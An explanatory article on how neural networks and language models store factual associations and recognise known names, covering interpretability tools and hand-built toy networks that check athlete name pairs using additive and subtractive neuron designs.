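# How neural networks memorise factual associations and recognise known facts

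## Recall, recognition and the parts of a network that carry them out

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called weights, which training sets through many small corrections on examples. Large language models are neural networks trained mainly to predict the next piece of a text, and they learn many specific facts in the process. For example, a good model will continue the words "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", an answer that comes from its weights, since the prompt doesn't contain it.

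Networks can also respond differently to inputs they have stored, such as "Michael Jordan", and inputs they haven't, such as a made-up name, whether or not they produce any fact about the person. Recognition is accepting an input as known or rejecting it as unknown, while recall is producing the item that belongs with it. For example, a person can recognise a face without recalling the name.

### Associations and rules

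The facts in question are associations, pairings that nobody could infer from other pairings. A network that has learned that "Manning" follows "Peyton" and "Williams" follows "Serena" still can't work out that "Ruth" follows "Babe", so it has to store that pair separately. English plurals, by contrast, follow a rule, so a learner who has seen "cats" and "dogs" can form "lamps" without having seen it.

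The Google DeepMind mechanistic interpretability team, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks, used this contrast to define pure memorisation in the fourth post of its series on how language models recall facts. In a pure memorisation task, past examples don't help with a new input beyond showing how common each answer is. If half the athletes on a list play baseball, "baseball" is a reasonable guess for the next name, but knowing LeBron James's team doesn't help anyone work out Donovan Mitchell's. The team also states the definition in terms of features, which are properties of an input that a network might represent. A microfeature picks out one example or a tight cluster ("is Michael Jordan"), while a macrofeature covers many ("first name is George"). In pure memorisation, no available macrofeature is relevant to the answer. The network therefore has to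 act as a lookup table, which is why the team came to doubt that the intermediate steps of fact lookup have any interpretable structure.

Few real facts have to be memorised without help from general rules or related facts. The plural of "child" must be memorised, but most nouns follow a rule. Two facts about the same item can also correlate, and storing them together then takes less capacity than storing them separately. Google DeepMind calls these cases memorisation with rules of thumb. It acknowledges that its own test case, the sports of 1,500 athletes, may partly be one of them, since a name's cultural origin could correlate with the sport. A single correct answer about a person is therefore weak evidence that the network has stored anything about that person.

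Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, also distinguishes factual links from conceptual ones. The link from Michael Jordan to basketball is factual, because it could have been otherwise, while the link from "bachelor" to "unmarried" is conceptual. The model forms both kinds of link in training. Either kind can be wrong, and the network will still retrieve it. "The model has this fact" can mean that the association is stored in the weights, where it is always present, or that it is currently active in the network's activations, the numbers it computes for a particular input, and Beckmann separates the two.

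### Four questions about one prompt

A question about a person's sport or birthday raises four issues that people often run together:

- Familiarity: does the network treat the name as one it has stored?
- Recall: can it produce the requested attribute from its weights?
- Truth: is the attribute it produces correct?
- Answering: does it offer an attribute at all, or does it abstain, with "I don't know" or some equivalent?

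The answer to all four questions is yes for Michael Jordan and his sport, so he is a poor test. Invented concepts are a better one. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined pieces of real terms and names into more than 60,000 concepts, such as "Battle for Wagner", and discarded any that appeared in a text collection of over 2.3 trillion tokens. They then queried six widely used, fairly small open models (7 to 12 billion parameters). When asked whether a concept existed, the models wrongly accepted that it did 16.2% of the time on average. When asked what the same concepts meant, they supplied a meaning 33.4% of the time, about twice as often. The models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain relatively often on real ones, so some abstention reflects a general tendency not to answer and has little to do with recognition.

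A network can also recognise without being able to recall. The online post *Computation in superposition* describes a tiny hand-built network that correctly separates famous from non-famous name pairs but does not retain the famous person's identity, so no later layer could determine that person's sport from its output.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) identifies a direction inside Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, that becomes active on names the model has no facts about. It also becomes active on the misspelled name "Michael Joordan", although a human reader asked for his sport would see the typo and answer "basketball". The direction signals only whether a name is familiar, so the model could still recall the right sport from what remains of the name. Whether treating the name as unknown is a mistake depends on whether one takes the input to be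 a new string or a reference to a known person.

Recall fails differently when the person is famous but the detail is obscure. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a celebrated paper in his field that he didn't write. Familiarity was high but recall failed, and the model gave a false answer instead of abstaining. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a much less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study, the model replied that it could not confidently name a paper. This accurately reflected the facts the model had stored, but gave the user no information about Batson's papers, which do exist.

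Models don't reliably abstain when asked about obscure real people. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), three popular models were asked for the title of the computer scientist Adam Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. Whether a model abstains also depends on more than whether it lacks the fact. Lindsey and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on an unknown name, Michael Batkin, whose sport was not stored in the model's weights. The model guessed "Pickleball" when given "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text to continue, but the same weights produced an apology when a user put the question to an assistant.

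A name shared by two people presents the opposite problem to a misspelling. Michael Jordan is also the name of a well-known statistician and machine-learning researcher at Berkeley. The name is familiar and the network outputs "basketball" at once, but that answer is correct only if the user meant the athlete. The network could store only the athlete, or it could store both men in a merged entry that later context has to separate, and the one-word answer is consistent with either.

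Experimenters have to simplify all this to label entities as known or unknown. Ferrando and colleagues counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, as unknown if it got every one wrong, and discarded the rest. "Known" in their work therefore means that recall succeeded, not that the entity appeared in the training text. They accept that lucky guesses will have caused some entities to be mislabelled.

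### From a name to an answer in a transformer

Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, first split text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Suppose for simplicity that every word of "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" is one token. The network replaces each token with its embedding, a fixed vector (12,288 numbers long in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model). "Jordan" has the same embedding after "Michael" as after "Alexis". Each position in the text then has a running vector, called the residual stream, and every layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it.

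Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key and a value vector at that position and every earlier one. The larger the dot product between the query and a position's key, the more of that position's value the head adds to the residual stream at the current position. In this prompt, an early head copies "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", whose vector then encodes both names.

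MLP layers then work on each position separately:

$$x' = x + W_{\text{down}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{up}}\,x + b_{\text{up}}) + b_{\text{down}}, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

Each row of $W_{\text{up}}$, together with its bias and the ReLU, makes one neuron. *How might LLMs store facts* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) gives an example in which the direction $m$ stands for "first name Michael", $j$ stands for "last name Jordan", and the neuron has the row $m + j$ and a bias of −1. Assuming that the input's dot product with each direction is 1 when that name is present and 0 when it is absent, the neuron outputs ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 for Michael Jordan and ReLU(1 + 0 − 1) = 0 for Michael Phelps. It also outputs 0 for Alexis Jordan, so it computes a logical AND of the two names. Without the bias and the ReLU, it would output 2 for Michael Jordan and 1 for each of the other two.

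When the neuron outputs 1, the layer adds the matching column of $W_{\text{down}}$ to the stream. If that column points in the direction for basketball, the layer has recalled the sport. The same column can also carry the Chicago Bulls and the number 23. The neuron's output separates the stored name from the near misses before any sport has entered the stream, so this toy layer produces a recognition signal during recall without any extra mechanism.

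The sport now sits at "Jordan", while the prediction happens at "of". A later attention head carries it across. Ferrando and colleagues observed this order of events in Gemma 2: early heads gather the name at its last token, and later heads move the attribute to the end of the prompt. A final matrix turns the vector at "of" into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities,

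$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

If the logit for "basketball" is 3 higher than the logit for "baseball", "basketball" is about twenty times as probable. The probabilities sum to one whatever the residual stream contains, so a network with no sport stored for Michael Batkin still produces a full distribution over next tokens, with none reserved for having no answer. Abstaining also requires the network to produce tokens, and some part of the network has to make those tokens more probable than "Pickleball".

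Sanderson and Sun count about 116 billion of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters in its MLP layers, but they caution that individual neurons very rarely represent a single thing such as Michael Jordan. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions by giving them overlapping patterns. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. This growth can take more dimensions to become useful than people expect. Sanderson and Sun retracted a demonstration that had seemed to fit 10,000 directions into 100 dimensions, all within a degree of perpendicular, after an error turned up in the code. At a looser 85 degrees, GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions have room for well over 40 billion directions, according to a viewer's estimate that they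 reprint. Overlapping features can interfere with each other. At 85 degrees, a feature at full strength also registers at 0.087 on its neighbour. One such leak is harmless, but ten with the same sign add up to 0.87, which is almost as much as if the neighbour were fully active. Superposition therefore depends on few features being active at once. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, think text mostly meets that condition (a passage on the Eiffel Tower seldom needs quantum physics), though they describe superposition as an initial theory that may turn out false.

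### What the research tools can show

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations to predict some property, such as known or unknown. If it predicts well on fresh examples, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. In Google DeepMind's study of athletes, features like "first name is George" persist through the layers that look up sports because the residual stream carries them along, but they don't affect which sport is looked up. A probe for "George" would succeed in those layers and reveal nothing about the lookup. A probe for the sport itself beats an uninformed guess even on the bare embedding of the last token of an athlete's name, before any lookup has taken place.

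Researchers often grade probes and other scores by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three known names score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two unknown names score 0.5 and 0.2. Five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUROC measures only ranking, so it doesn't supply a cut-off for accepting a name as known. A high AUROC also doesn't show by itself that the network uses what the score measures.

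A probe needs someone to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't. It is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions out of a very large set,

$$x \approx \sum_i a_i(x)\, d_i + b,$$

with a training penalty that keeps most of the strengths $a_i$ at zero. Each pair of a strength and a direction is a latent, and researchers work out what a latent stands for by looking at the texts that activate it. This is how Ferrando and colleagues came upon their unknown-name direction. The evidence at that point is still correlational, and the method has troubles of its own: Beckmann and Queloz list latents that fail to generalise beyond the SAE's training data, latents that split or absorb one another, misreadings by the people who inspect them, and some that reflect mere statistical artefacts.

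Finding what causes a network's answer requires changing something inside the network and observing the effect. Activation patching does this by copying activations from one run into another. Ferrando and colleagues ran Gemma 2 on a prompt about a known entity, then on one about an unknown entity, and replaced the activations at one place in the second run with those from the first. If the logit gap between the right and wrong answers was 4 in the first run and 0 in the second, and the patch raises the second to 3, patching that place has restored three quarters of the effect. Such a result shows that the activations there are enough to change the answer, but it doesn't show how the network computed the answer. The place may just pass on the result of earlier computation.

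Steering adds a chosen direction to the stream, $x \leftarrow x + \alpha d$, to test how the output changes. Beckmann and Queloz use a well-known case to show why this step matters. Anthropic researchers had found a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for the Golden Gate Bridge across languages and in pictures, and that reached its strongest values only for that bridge. This activity could still have been a by-product that didn't affect the model's output. The researchers then held the latent at ten times its normal maximum, and when asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

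Steering at ten times the normal maximum weakens the evidence, because a push that large may put the network in a state it never reaches by itself, and any large push might disrupt its behaviour. Ferrando and colleagues steered at about twice the length of the residual stream vector, and they checked for general disruption by repeating the experiment with ten random latents at the same strength. It is harder to rule out that the push creates an unnatural state. Lindsey and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's computations in a more readable substitute model, treated the resulting diagrams as hypotheses, and tested them by suppressing or boosting features in Claude itself. Most of the predictions about known and unknown names held up, but only at strengths well above those the features reach naturally, and the researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

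## Recognising valid name pairs with a few neurons

The tiny name-checking network mentioned earlier was built for a task that a person can check by hand. The network receives one first name and one last name. It must accept the pair if it belongs to one of eight famous athletes, such as Babe Ruth, Serena Williams, Peyton Manning, Lionel Messi or Michael Jordan, and reject any mixture, such as Peyton Ruth. Each of the sixteen names has its own input, which is 1 when the name is present and 0 otherwise. These inputs carry no information about spelling or meaning, so no rule can help and every valid pair is an association in the strict sense.

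Eight first names and eight last names make 64 combinations, of which 8 are valid and 56 are mixtures. A network that rejected every combination would be right 87.5% of the time without storing any pairs. Knowing only one of the names doesn't help to tell whether a pair is valid, because each name occurs in one valid pair and seven mixtures.

### Why one score per name fails

Suppose a network gives each name a score, adds the two scores and accepts the pair if the total is above a threshold $\theta$. Write $a$ for the scores of first names and $b$ for the scores of last names. To accept Babe Ruth and Peyton Manning, the network needs

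$$a_{\text{Babe}} + b_{\text{Ruth}} > \theta \quad\text{and}\quad a_{\text{Peyton}} + b_{\text{Manning}} > \theta,$$

and to reject the two mixtures it needs

$$a_{\text{Babe}} + b_{\text{Manning}} \le \theta \quad\text{and}\quad a_{\text{Peyton}} + b_{\text{Ruth}} \le \theta.$$

Adding the two conditions in the first line shows that the four scores sum to more than $2\theta$, but adding the two in the second line shows that they sum to at most $2\theta$. This is a contradiction, so no choice of scores works, no matter how long the network trains or how precise its weights are. Two valid pairs with no name in common are enough to cause the problem.

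Passing the sum through a single ReLU neuron doesn't help. A ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so a cut-off on the neuron's output amounts to a cut-off on the sum. Giving the neuron a negative output weight reverses all four inequalities and leads to the same contradiction. If the names affect the verdict only through one layer of ReLU neurons, that layer needs at least two neurons.

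### An additive network with six neurons

The additive network avoids the contradiction by applying a ReLU to several partial sums before it adds anything up. Each athlete has a three-bit code, and each code corresponds to three of the six neurons:

| Athlete | Code | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Babe Ruth | 111 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Serena Williams | 110 | 1, 2, 6 |
| Peyton Manning | 101 | 1, 3, 5 |
| Lionel Messi | 100 | 1, 5, 6 |
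| Michael Jordan | 000 | 4, 5, 6 |

The other three athletes have the codes 011, 010 and 001. Neurons 1, 2 and 3 stand for a 1 in the first, second and third bit, and neurons 4, 5 and 6 stand for a 0 in the same places. Both names of an athlete connect to that athlete's three neurons with weight 1 and to the other three with weight 0. Neuron $k$ then computes

$$h_k = \mathrm{ReLU}(F_k + L_k - 1),$$

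where $F_k$ is 1 if the first name connects to the neuron and $L_k$ is 1 if the last name does. The neuron outputs 1 when both names connect to it and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the six outputs and accepts the pair if the total is above 2.5.

For Peyton Manning, neurons 1, 3 and 5 each receive both names and output 1. The total is 3, which is 0.5 above the threshold of 2.5, so the network accepts the pair. For Peyton Ruth, only neurons 1 and 3 receive both names. Neuron 2 receives only "Ruth" and neuron 5 only "Peyton". The total is 2, which is 0.5 below the threshold, so the network rejects the pair. Babe connects to neurons 1, 2 and 3 and Jordan to 4, 5 and 6, so no neuron receives both names of Babe Jordan. The total is 0, which is 2.5 below the threshold.

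The total is the number of bits on which the two names' codes agree. Each first name has three last names whose codes differ from its own in one bit, three that differ in two bits and one that differs in all three. Of the 56 mixtures, 24 therefore score 2, another 24 score 1 and the remaining 8 score 0. Lowering the threshold from 2.5 to 1.5 would cause false recognition of the 24 mixtures that score 2, such as Peyton Ruth. The codes are arbitrary, so Peyton Ruth doesn't score higher than Babe Jordan because of anything about the people.

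For $N$ pairs the design needs codes of $\log_2 N$ bits (rounded up), $2\log_2 N$ neurons and a threshold of $\log_2 N - 0.5$. This saves no neurons at four pairs, where four neurons could each recognise one person, but 64 pairs need only 12 neurons instead of 64, and about a million pairs need 40. Near misses also become a smaller share of the mixtures. For a given first name, 3 of the 7 wrong last names are near misses when there are eight pairs, compared with 6 of the 63 when there are 64.

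Each neuron in this network responds to more than one person. Neuron 1, for example, responds to Ruth, Williams, Manning and Messi. Only the pattern across neurons identifies a particular person, so the network computes in superposition. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, analysed a more general version of this idea. In their simplest case, as here, each input belongs to at most one pair. Both members of a pair connect to the same randomly chosen set of neurons. These neurons again have a bias of −1, so a neuron in the set outputs 1 only if both members are present. The random sets overlap, so an active pair also produces weak signals for pairs that share some of its neurons. The next step averages over each pair's set of neurons, which dilutes these stray signals, and a further threshold removes them.

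Their network needs on the order of $\sqrt{N}\log N$ neurons for $N$ pairs, many more than $2\log_2 N$, because its task is harder. It has to produce a separate answer for every pair, whereas the name-checking network only outputs whether a pair is valid. Their network's inputs are also already compressed into as few dimensions as it has neurons, while the name-checking network has a separate input for each name.

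### A subtractive network with two neurons

The second hand-built network needs only two neurons, whatever the number of pairs. Each first name has a different score, which can be any number, and the matching last name has the negative of that score, so valid pairs add up to zero. For example, reading each athlete's three-bit code as a binary number and adding 1 gives Babe 8, Serena 7, Peyton 6, Lionel 5 and Michael 1. Ruth is then −8, Williams −7, Manning −6, Messi −5 and Jordan −1.

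Let $s$ be the sum of the two scores. The neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-s)$. At most one of them is active for any input, and together they output the size of the remainder:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-s) = |s|.$$

The network accepts the pair if this total is below 0.5. Peyton Manning gives 6 − 6 = 0, so neither neuron activates and the network accepts the pair. Peyton Ruth gives 6 − 8 = −2, which activates the second neuron, and Babe Jordan gives 8 − 1 = 7, which activates the first. Different whole-number scores differ by at least 1, so every mixed pair has a total above 0.5.

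The impossibility proof still applies to the sum $s$. Babe Ruth and Peyton Manning each give 0, while the mixtures Babe Manning and Peyton Ruth give 2 and −2, so the valid pairs and the mixtures both total zero. No single threshold on $s$ can separate the two groups, because the mixtures fall on both sides of the valid pairs. The two neurons instead test whether $s$ is close enough to zero, which is true only for the valid pairs.

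The subtractive network accepts a name pair by default, and activity in its neurons is evidence against the pair. The additive network instead rejects by default and needs activity in its neurons as evidence that a pair is valid.

### What training produces

The designers trained a network with one layer of six neurons on the eight-athlete task. Six neurons were enough for the additive solution, and the designers expected little room for anything else. A couple of the trained neurons worked additively, but the rest formed pairs that gave opposite scores to the two halves of a famous name and pushed the output towards "not famous" when the scores didn't cancel. The designers hadn't anticipated this cancellation, and they later built the two-neuron network to show it on its own.

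They also trained networks with only two neurons, using LeakyReLU, a variant of ReLU that multiplies negative inputs by a small slope $\alpha$ instead of setting them to zero. Two such neurons with opposite inputs still detect a remainder, since their outputs add up to $(1-\alpha)|s|$. Training reliably found the cancelling solution when the neurons started with negative scores. It could also succeed from other starting points, but it then needed either an aggressive learning-rate schedule or the randomness of training on small batches to escape poor solutions.

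To test how stable the solution was, the designers added random noise to every learned parameter, in proportion to the parameter's size. Noise of about 10% was enough to lower the accuracy, but further training restored a perfect score. Recovery became harder with more noise.

The hand-set scores show why 10% is a lot for this design. Noise of that size on Babe's 8 and Ruth's −8 gives their sum a standard deviation of about 1.1, more than the gap of 1 between neighbouring scores. The additive network would suffer too, since the same noise gives a valid pair's total a standard deviation of about 0.43 relative to the threshold, against a margin of 0.5. But the two designs get worse at very different rates. With 64 pairs and scores from 1 to 64, the largest cancelling pair would be off by about 9, while the additive figure would rise only to about 0.74.

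In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) independently found the same mixture of methods. They randomly divided 16 input variables into eight pairs and trained a network with 16 neurons to output "true" whenever both variables in at least one pair were on. The training set held 30,000 random examples with two to six variables on, and true and false cases were equally likely.

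The researchers then sorted the trained neurons by the sign of their connection to the output. Among the neurons that pushed the output towards "true", the two members of each couple had almost identical weights. For example, inputs 3 and 11, which were a couple, had positive weights on the same six neurons. Inputs 3 and 4 were not a couple, and their positive weights overlapped on only two of those neurons, so switching on both produced a much weaker signal. The trained network uses the additive design, with learned codes instead of hand-written ones.

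The neurons that pushed towards "false" had the opposite arrangement. On neuron 3, inputs 3 and 11 had weights of opposite sign and largely cancelled, while inputs 3 and 4 both had positive weights and activated the neuron strongly. Adler and colleagues call such neurons negative witnesses. In their network, these neurons offset the unwanted positive signal that came from overlapping codes.

Exact cancellation alone could not have solved their task. If a stray third input is on together with inputs 3 and 11, the right answer is still "true", but the stray input leaves a remainder. The two-neuron network works only if it receives exactly one first name and one last name.

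The 16-neuron network learned overlapping codes even though it had enough neurons to give each couple two of its own. Adler and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that gradient descent finds overlapping codes because they far outnumber solutions with one neuron per couple. They also report that the balance between the two kinds of neuron follows the training data. When 90% of the examples were true instead of half, very few neurons pushed towards "false".

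Adler and colleagues could also recover the pairing from the first-layer weights alone. They took the absolute value of every weight and matched each input with the one whose absolute weights correlated most strongly with its own. Absolute values work because the members of a couple have equal weights on some neurons and opposite weights on others. They repeated this for ten random pairings at each of several network sizes. The procedure recovered nearly every couple whenever the network had enough training data to do well on new inputs.

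There is also evidence for the additive method in language models, though it is older and less complete. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons that respond to 21 two-word phrases in Pythia, a family of small open models. One phrase was "social security", whose words mean something different apart. They found three neurons in the same layer that were active on the phrase and mostly inactive when only one of its words was present. Each neuron also responded to many unrelated phrases, some more strongly than to "social security". But the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination in the sample.

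The early layers of these models also tended to combine large input weights with strongly negative biases, which neurons require to activate only when several inputs are present together. But Gurnee and colleagues themselves added up the three activations, so their result doesn't show whether any later layer computes that sum.

### Shared names and unlisted names

The eight athletes are a convenient set because no two of them share a name. Suppose instead that a network has to store the basketball player Michael Jordan, the swimmer Michael Phelps and the American politician Barbara Jordan, and to reject Barbara Phelps. Exact cancellation can't do this. Writing each name for its score,

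$$\text{Barbara} + \text{Phelps} = (\text{Michael} + \text{Phelps}) + (\text{Barbara} + \text{Jordan}) - (\text{Michael} + \text{Jordan}).$$

If the three stored pairs each sum to zero, Barbara Phelps does too. Adding more neurons of the same kind doesn't change this, because the identity holds for every set of scores.

The problem gets worse with a realistic list of names. All the first names in a chain of overlapping pairs end up with the same score, and all the last names end up with the opposite score, so the network accepts every combination within the chain. A list with many Michaels and many Jordans would soon merge into a few large groups, and the network could not tell valid pairs from invalid ones within a group.

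The small example becomes solvable if the network accepts a small range of sums. With Michael set to 0, Jordan to −1, Phelps to 1 and Barbara to 2, the stored pairs Michael Jordan, Michael Phelps and Barbara Jordan sum to −1, 1 and 1, while Barbara Phelps sums to 3. A network that accepts any sum from −1 to 1 classifies all four pairs correctly.

Slack doesn't solve the general problem, though. Suppose there are three first names and three last names, and each last name forms valid pairs with a different two of the first names. One of the last names must then pair with the first names that have the lowest and highest scores, so both of those sums fall inside the accepted range. The remaining first name's sum with that last name lies between them, so the network wrongly accepts that pair too.

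The additive network can store the original three people exactly. Give Michael Jordan the code 000, Michael Phelps 001 and Barbara Jordan 010. Where a shared name has codes that differ on some bit, connect it to both of that bit's neurons:

| Name | First bit | Second bit | Third bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael | 0 | 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Barbara | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Jordan | 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| Phelps | 0 | 0 | 1 |

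Each of the three stored pairs now agrees on every bit and scores 3. Barbara Phelps agrees only on the first bit and scores 1, well below the threshold.

This success depends on the choice of codes. If Michael Jordan had the code 000 and Michael Phelps had 111, "Michael" would connect to all six neurons, and every last name would score 3 with it. The network would then wrongly accept Michael Manning and Michael Ruth. The more people share a name, the more neurons it connects to, and the fewer false pairs containing that name the network can reject.

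Adler and Shavit handled the same difficulty in their general construction by treating rare and common inputs differently. A rare input, which belongs to at most $N^{1/4}$ pairs (ten in a list of 10,000), receives the code of each of those pairs. A more common input receives a single code of its own for use with every partner. Pairs that combine a common input with a rare one need further machinery, including a detector for when two common inputs are active at once.

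A different weakness appears when neither name belongs to a stored pair. Suppose both networks have inputs for such a first name and last name, and all the weights from those inputs are zero. In the subtractive network the two scores add up to 0 + 0 = 0, the same value as for Peyton Manning, so the network wrongly accepts the pair. In the additive network every neuron receives 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 and outputs 0, so the total is 0 and the network rejects the pair. Both networks reject a stored name paired with an unlisted one. For example, Peyton with an unlisted last name leaves a remainder of 6 in the subtractive network, and in the additive network no neuron receives input from both names.

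This case assumes that unlisted names have zero weights. If their weights instead started at random values and never changed in training, the names would get random scores, which would seldom cancel exactly. Even so, the case shows that one signal can separate valid pairs from mixtures perfectly and still fail on unfamiliar input. The subtractive network detects contradictions between what it has stored about each name, and it has stored nothing about unknown names. A test set made only of mixtures would not reveal the difference between the two designs.

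### Where two neurons keep the pairs

Because two neurons are enough for any number of pairs, storing more pairs may seem to require no extra capacity. There is a similar result elsewhere in mathematics. Suppose each name has a short vector instead of a score, and a pair is valid when the dot product of its two vectors is positive. According to *Sign rank versus VC dimension* (2015), three dimensions are necessary and sufficient for any number of pairs from four upwards.

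The subtractive scores provide such vectors. With whole-number scores, $\tfrac14 - (a+b)^2$ is positive when $a + b = 0$ and negative otherwise. This expression is the dot product of $(\tfrac14 - a^2,\, -2a,\, -1)$ and $(1,\, b,\, b^2)$. The vectors always have three dimensions, but their entries grow with the square of the scores, which a count of neurons or dimensions does not measure.

Counting bits gives a lower limit on the size of a network that can learn any matching of names. There are $N!$ ways to match $N$ first names with $N$ last names, so specifying one takes $\log_2(N!)$ bits. That is about 15 bits for eight pairs, about 8,500 for a thousand and about 18.5 million for a million. A network whose weights contain $k$ bits can be in at most $2^k$ different states, and each state recognises only one set of pairs. Adler and Shavit state this as a theorem for any system controlled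 by a string of parameters, whatever its structure or activation function. If the system never errs, then for almost all the functions in a family, the string needs at least as many bits as the base-2 logarithm of the family's size.

Although the subtractive network has only two neurons, the storage it needs grows with the list in two ways. Each neuron needs a weight for every name, and the weights must become more precise because $N$ pairs need $N$ distinguishable scores. A 16-bit number has at most 65,536 values. With more pairs than that, two first names would have to share a score, and each would also cancel with the other's last name.

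The additive network stores the same information across several weights. Peyton's code of 101 is held in weights that are each 0 or 1, while the subtractive network stores the whole code as a single score of 6. The additive network's neuron count is logarithmic in $N$, but each of its $2\log_2 N$ neurons has $2N$ incoming connections. Adler and Shavit's own network has no such wide layer of inputs. With $n$ neurons it has on the order of $n^2$ weights per layer, which is why it needs roughly $\sqrt{N}$ neurons.

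Designs between these two extremes also exist. Checking whether a first name and a last name have the same code is the same problem as checking whether two binary numbers are equal, which Kilic, Sima and Bruck (2022), in *On Algebraic Constructions of Neural Networks with Small Weights*, studied in detail. For two $n$-bit numbers $x$ and $y$, a single cancelling sum does the job:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} 2^{\,i-1}(x_i - y_i) = 0 \quad\text{exactly when } x = y.$$

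The weights here double with every bit, and some exponential growth like this is unavoidable with one sum. Several sums can avoid it: Kilic and colleagues show how to compare two 8-bit numbers using four sums whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1. All four sums equal zero when, and only when, the numbers are equal.

Eight bits are enough to label 256 name pairs, and three designs can use these labels to recognise the pairs. The first uses one cancelling sum, which needs two neurons and 256 different scores. The second uses four sums and eight neurons, two for each sum, but no name needs a score larger than 7 in magnitude. The third, the additive network, needs sixteen neurons, but its weights are only 0 and 1. The designs with more neurons need less precision in each weight.

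The same trade-off applies when a network memorises arbitrary labels for separate points. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that a very deep, narrow network can memorise $N$ labels with only about $\sqrt{N}$ parameters. Their construction packs many labels into the digits of one large weight and uses the later layers to extract them one by one. They also proved that this precision is unavoidable, because a network with $N^{1-\epsilon}$ parameters, for $\epsilon$ between 0 and ½, needs weights of about $N^{\epsilon}$ bits each, ignoring logarithmic factors. They leave open whether ordinary training can find solutions with far fewer parameters than labels.

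### What remains after the verdict

Both designs are perfect on the eight athletes if the network only has to classify name pairs as valid or invalid, but they differ in the information they provide to later layers. In the subtractive network, both neurons output 0 for Peyton Manning, Babe Ruth and every other athlete on the list, so a later layer can't use them to look up anyone's sport. The neurons retain more information about inputs that the network rejects, because the size and sign of the remainder depend on which names were mixed.

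The additive network's neurons output 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 for Peyton Manning and 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 for Babe Ruth. These patterns match the athletes' codes, so a later layer could use them to retrieve an athlete's sport or team. Only the final step, which sums the six outputs, discards the athlete's identity. The designers therefore suspect that larger networks use the additive method where they need to retrieve facts about people they recognise, but they have not tested this.

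A transformer could still identify the person even if one of its layers used the subtractive method, because the residual stream would still contain information about both names. A later layer could combine the names again and retrieve "football" for Peyton Manning. Recognition and recall would then be two separate computations on the same input.

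## Memorising a label for every pair

In the athlete task, each name had one valid partner and the network only had to answer yes or no. Many factual questions instead combine a person with an attribute, such as a sport or a birth year, and each combination has its own answer. The simplest model of this gives every pair of inputs an arbitrary label, which makes the task pure memorisation.

Memorising a random label for every pair takes far more storage than memorising which names go together. Matching a thousand first names one-to-one with a thousand last names takes about 8,500 bits, but storing a random yes or no for each of the million combinations takes a million bits, because no description of a random table is reliably shorter than the table.

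### A random table of bits

*Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (Boris the Brave, April 2025) describes a small network trained on such a table. The network receives two tokens, each with $m$ possible values, and has to output the bit in the matching row and column. The first token stands for an entity such as Michael Jordan and the second for a property such as "plays sport". The network adds the two embeddings, passes the sum through one layer of ReLU neurons and computes one logit for 0 and one for 1. Every training step used all $m^2$ pairs.

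The network learned the whole table once it had about $m^2/2$ parameters, or one parameter for every two bits. This rate held over a reasonable range of sizes, and using random rather than exactly perpendicular embeddings made little difference. The best solution that Boris the Brave could construct by hand reached only 1.58 bits per parameter ($\log_2 3$), the most that a weight with three possible values can hold. He therefore couldn't explain exactly how the trained network worked.

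He did find a useful way to think about the problem. If every token has its own perpendicular direction, neuron $i$ computes

$$h_i(a,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{ia} + W'_{ib} + c_i)$$

for row $a$ and column $b$. Working this out for every row and column gives a table of the neuron's outputs, and the output layer adds the tables of all the neurons together. Training has to find tables that add up to the target.

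His example has three rows and three columns, and two neurons are enough:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\0&1&0\\1&0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&0&0\\1&0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

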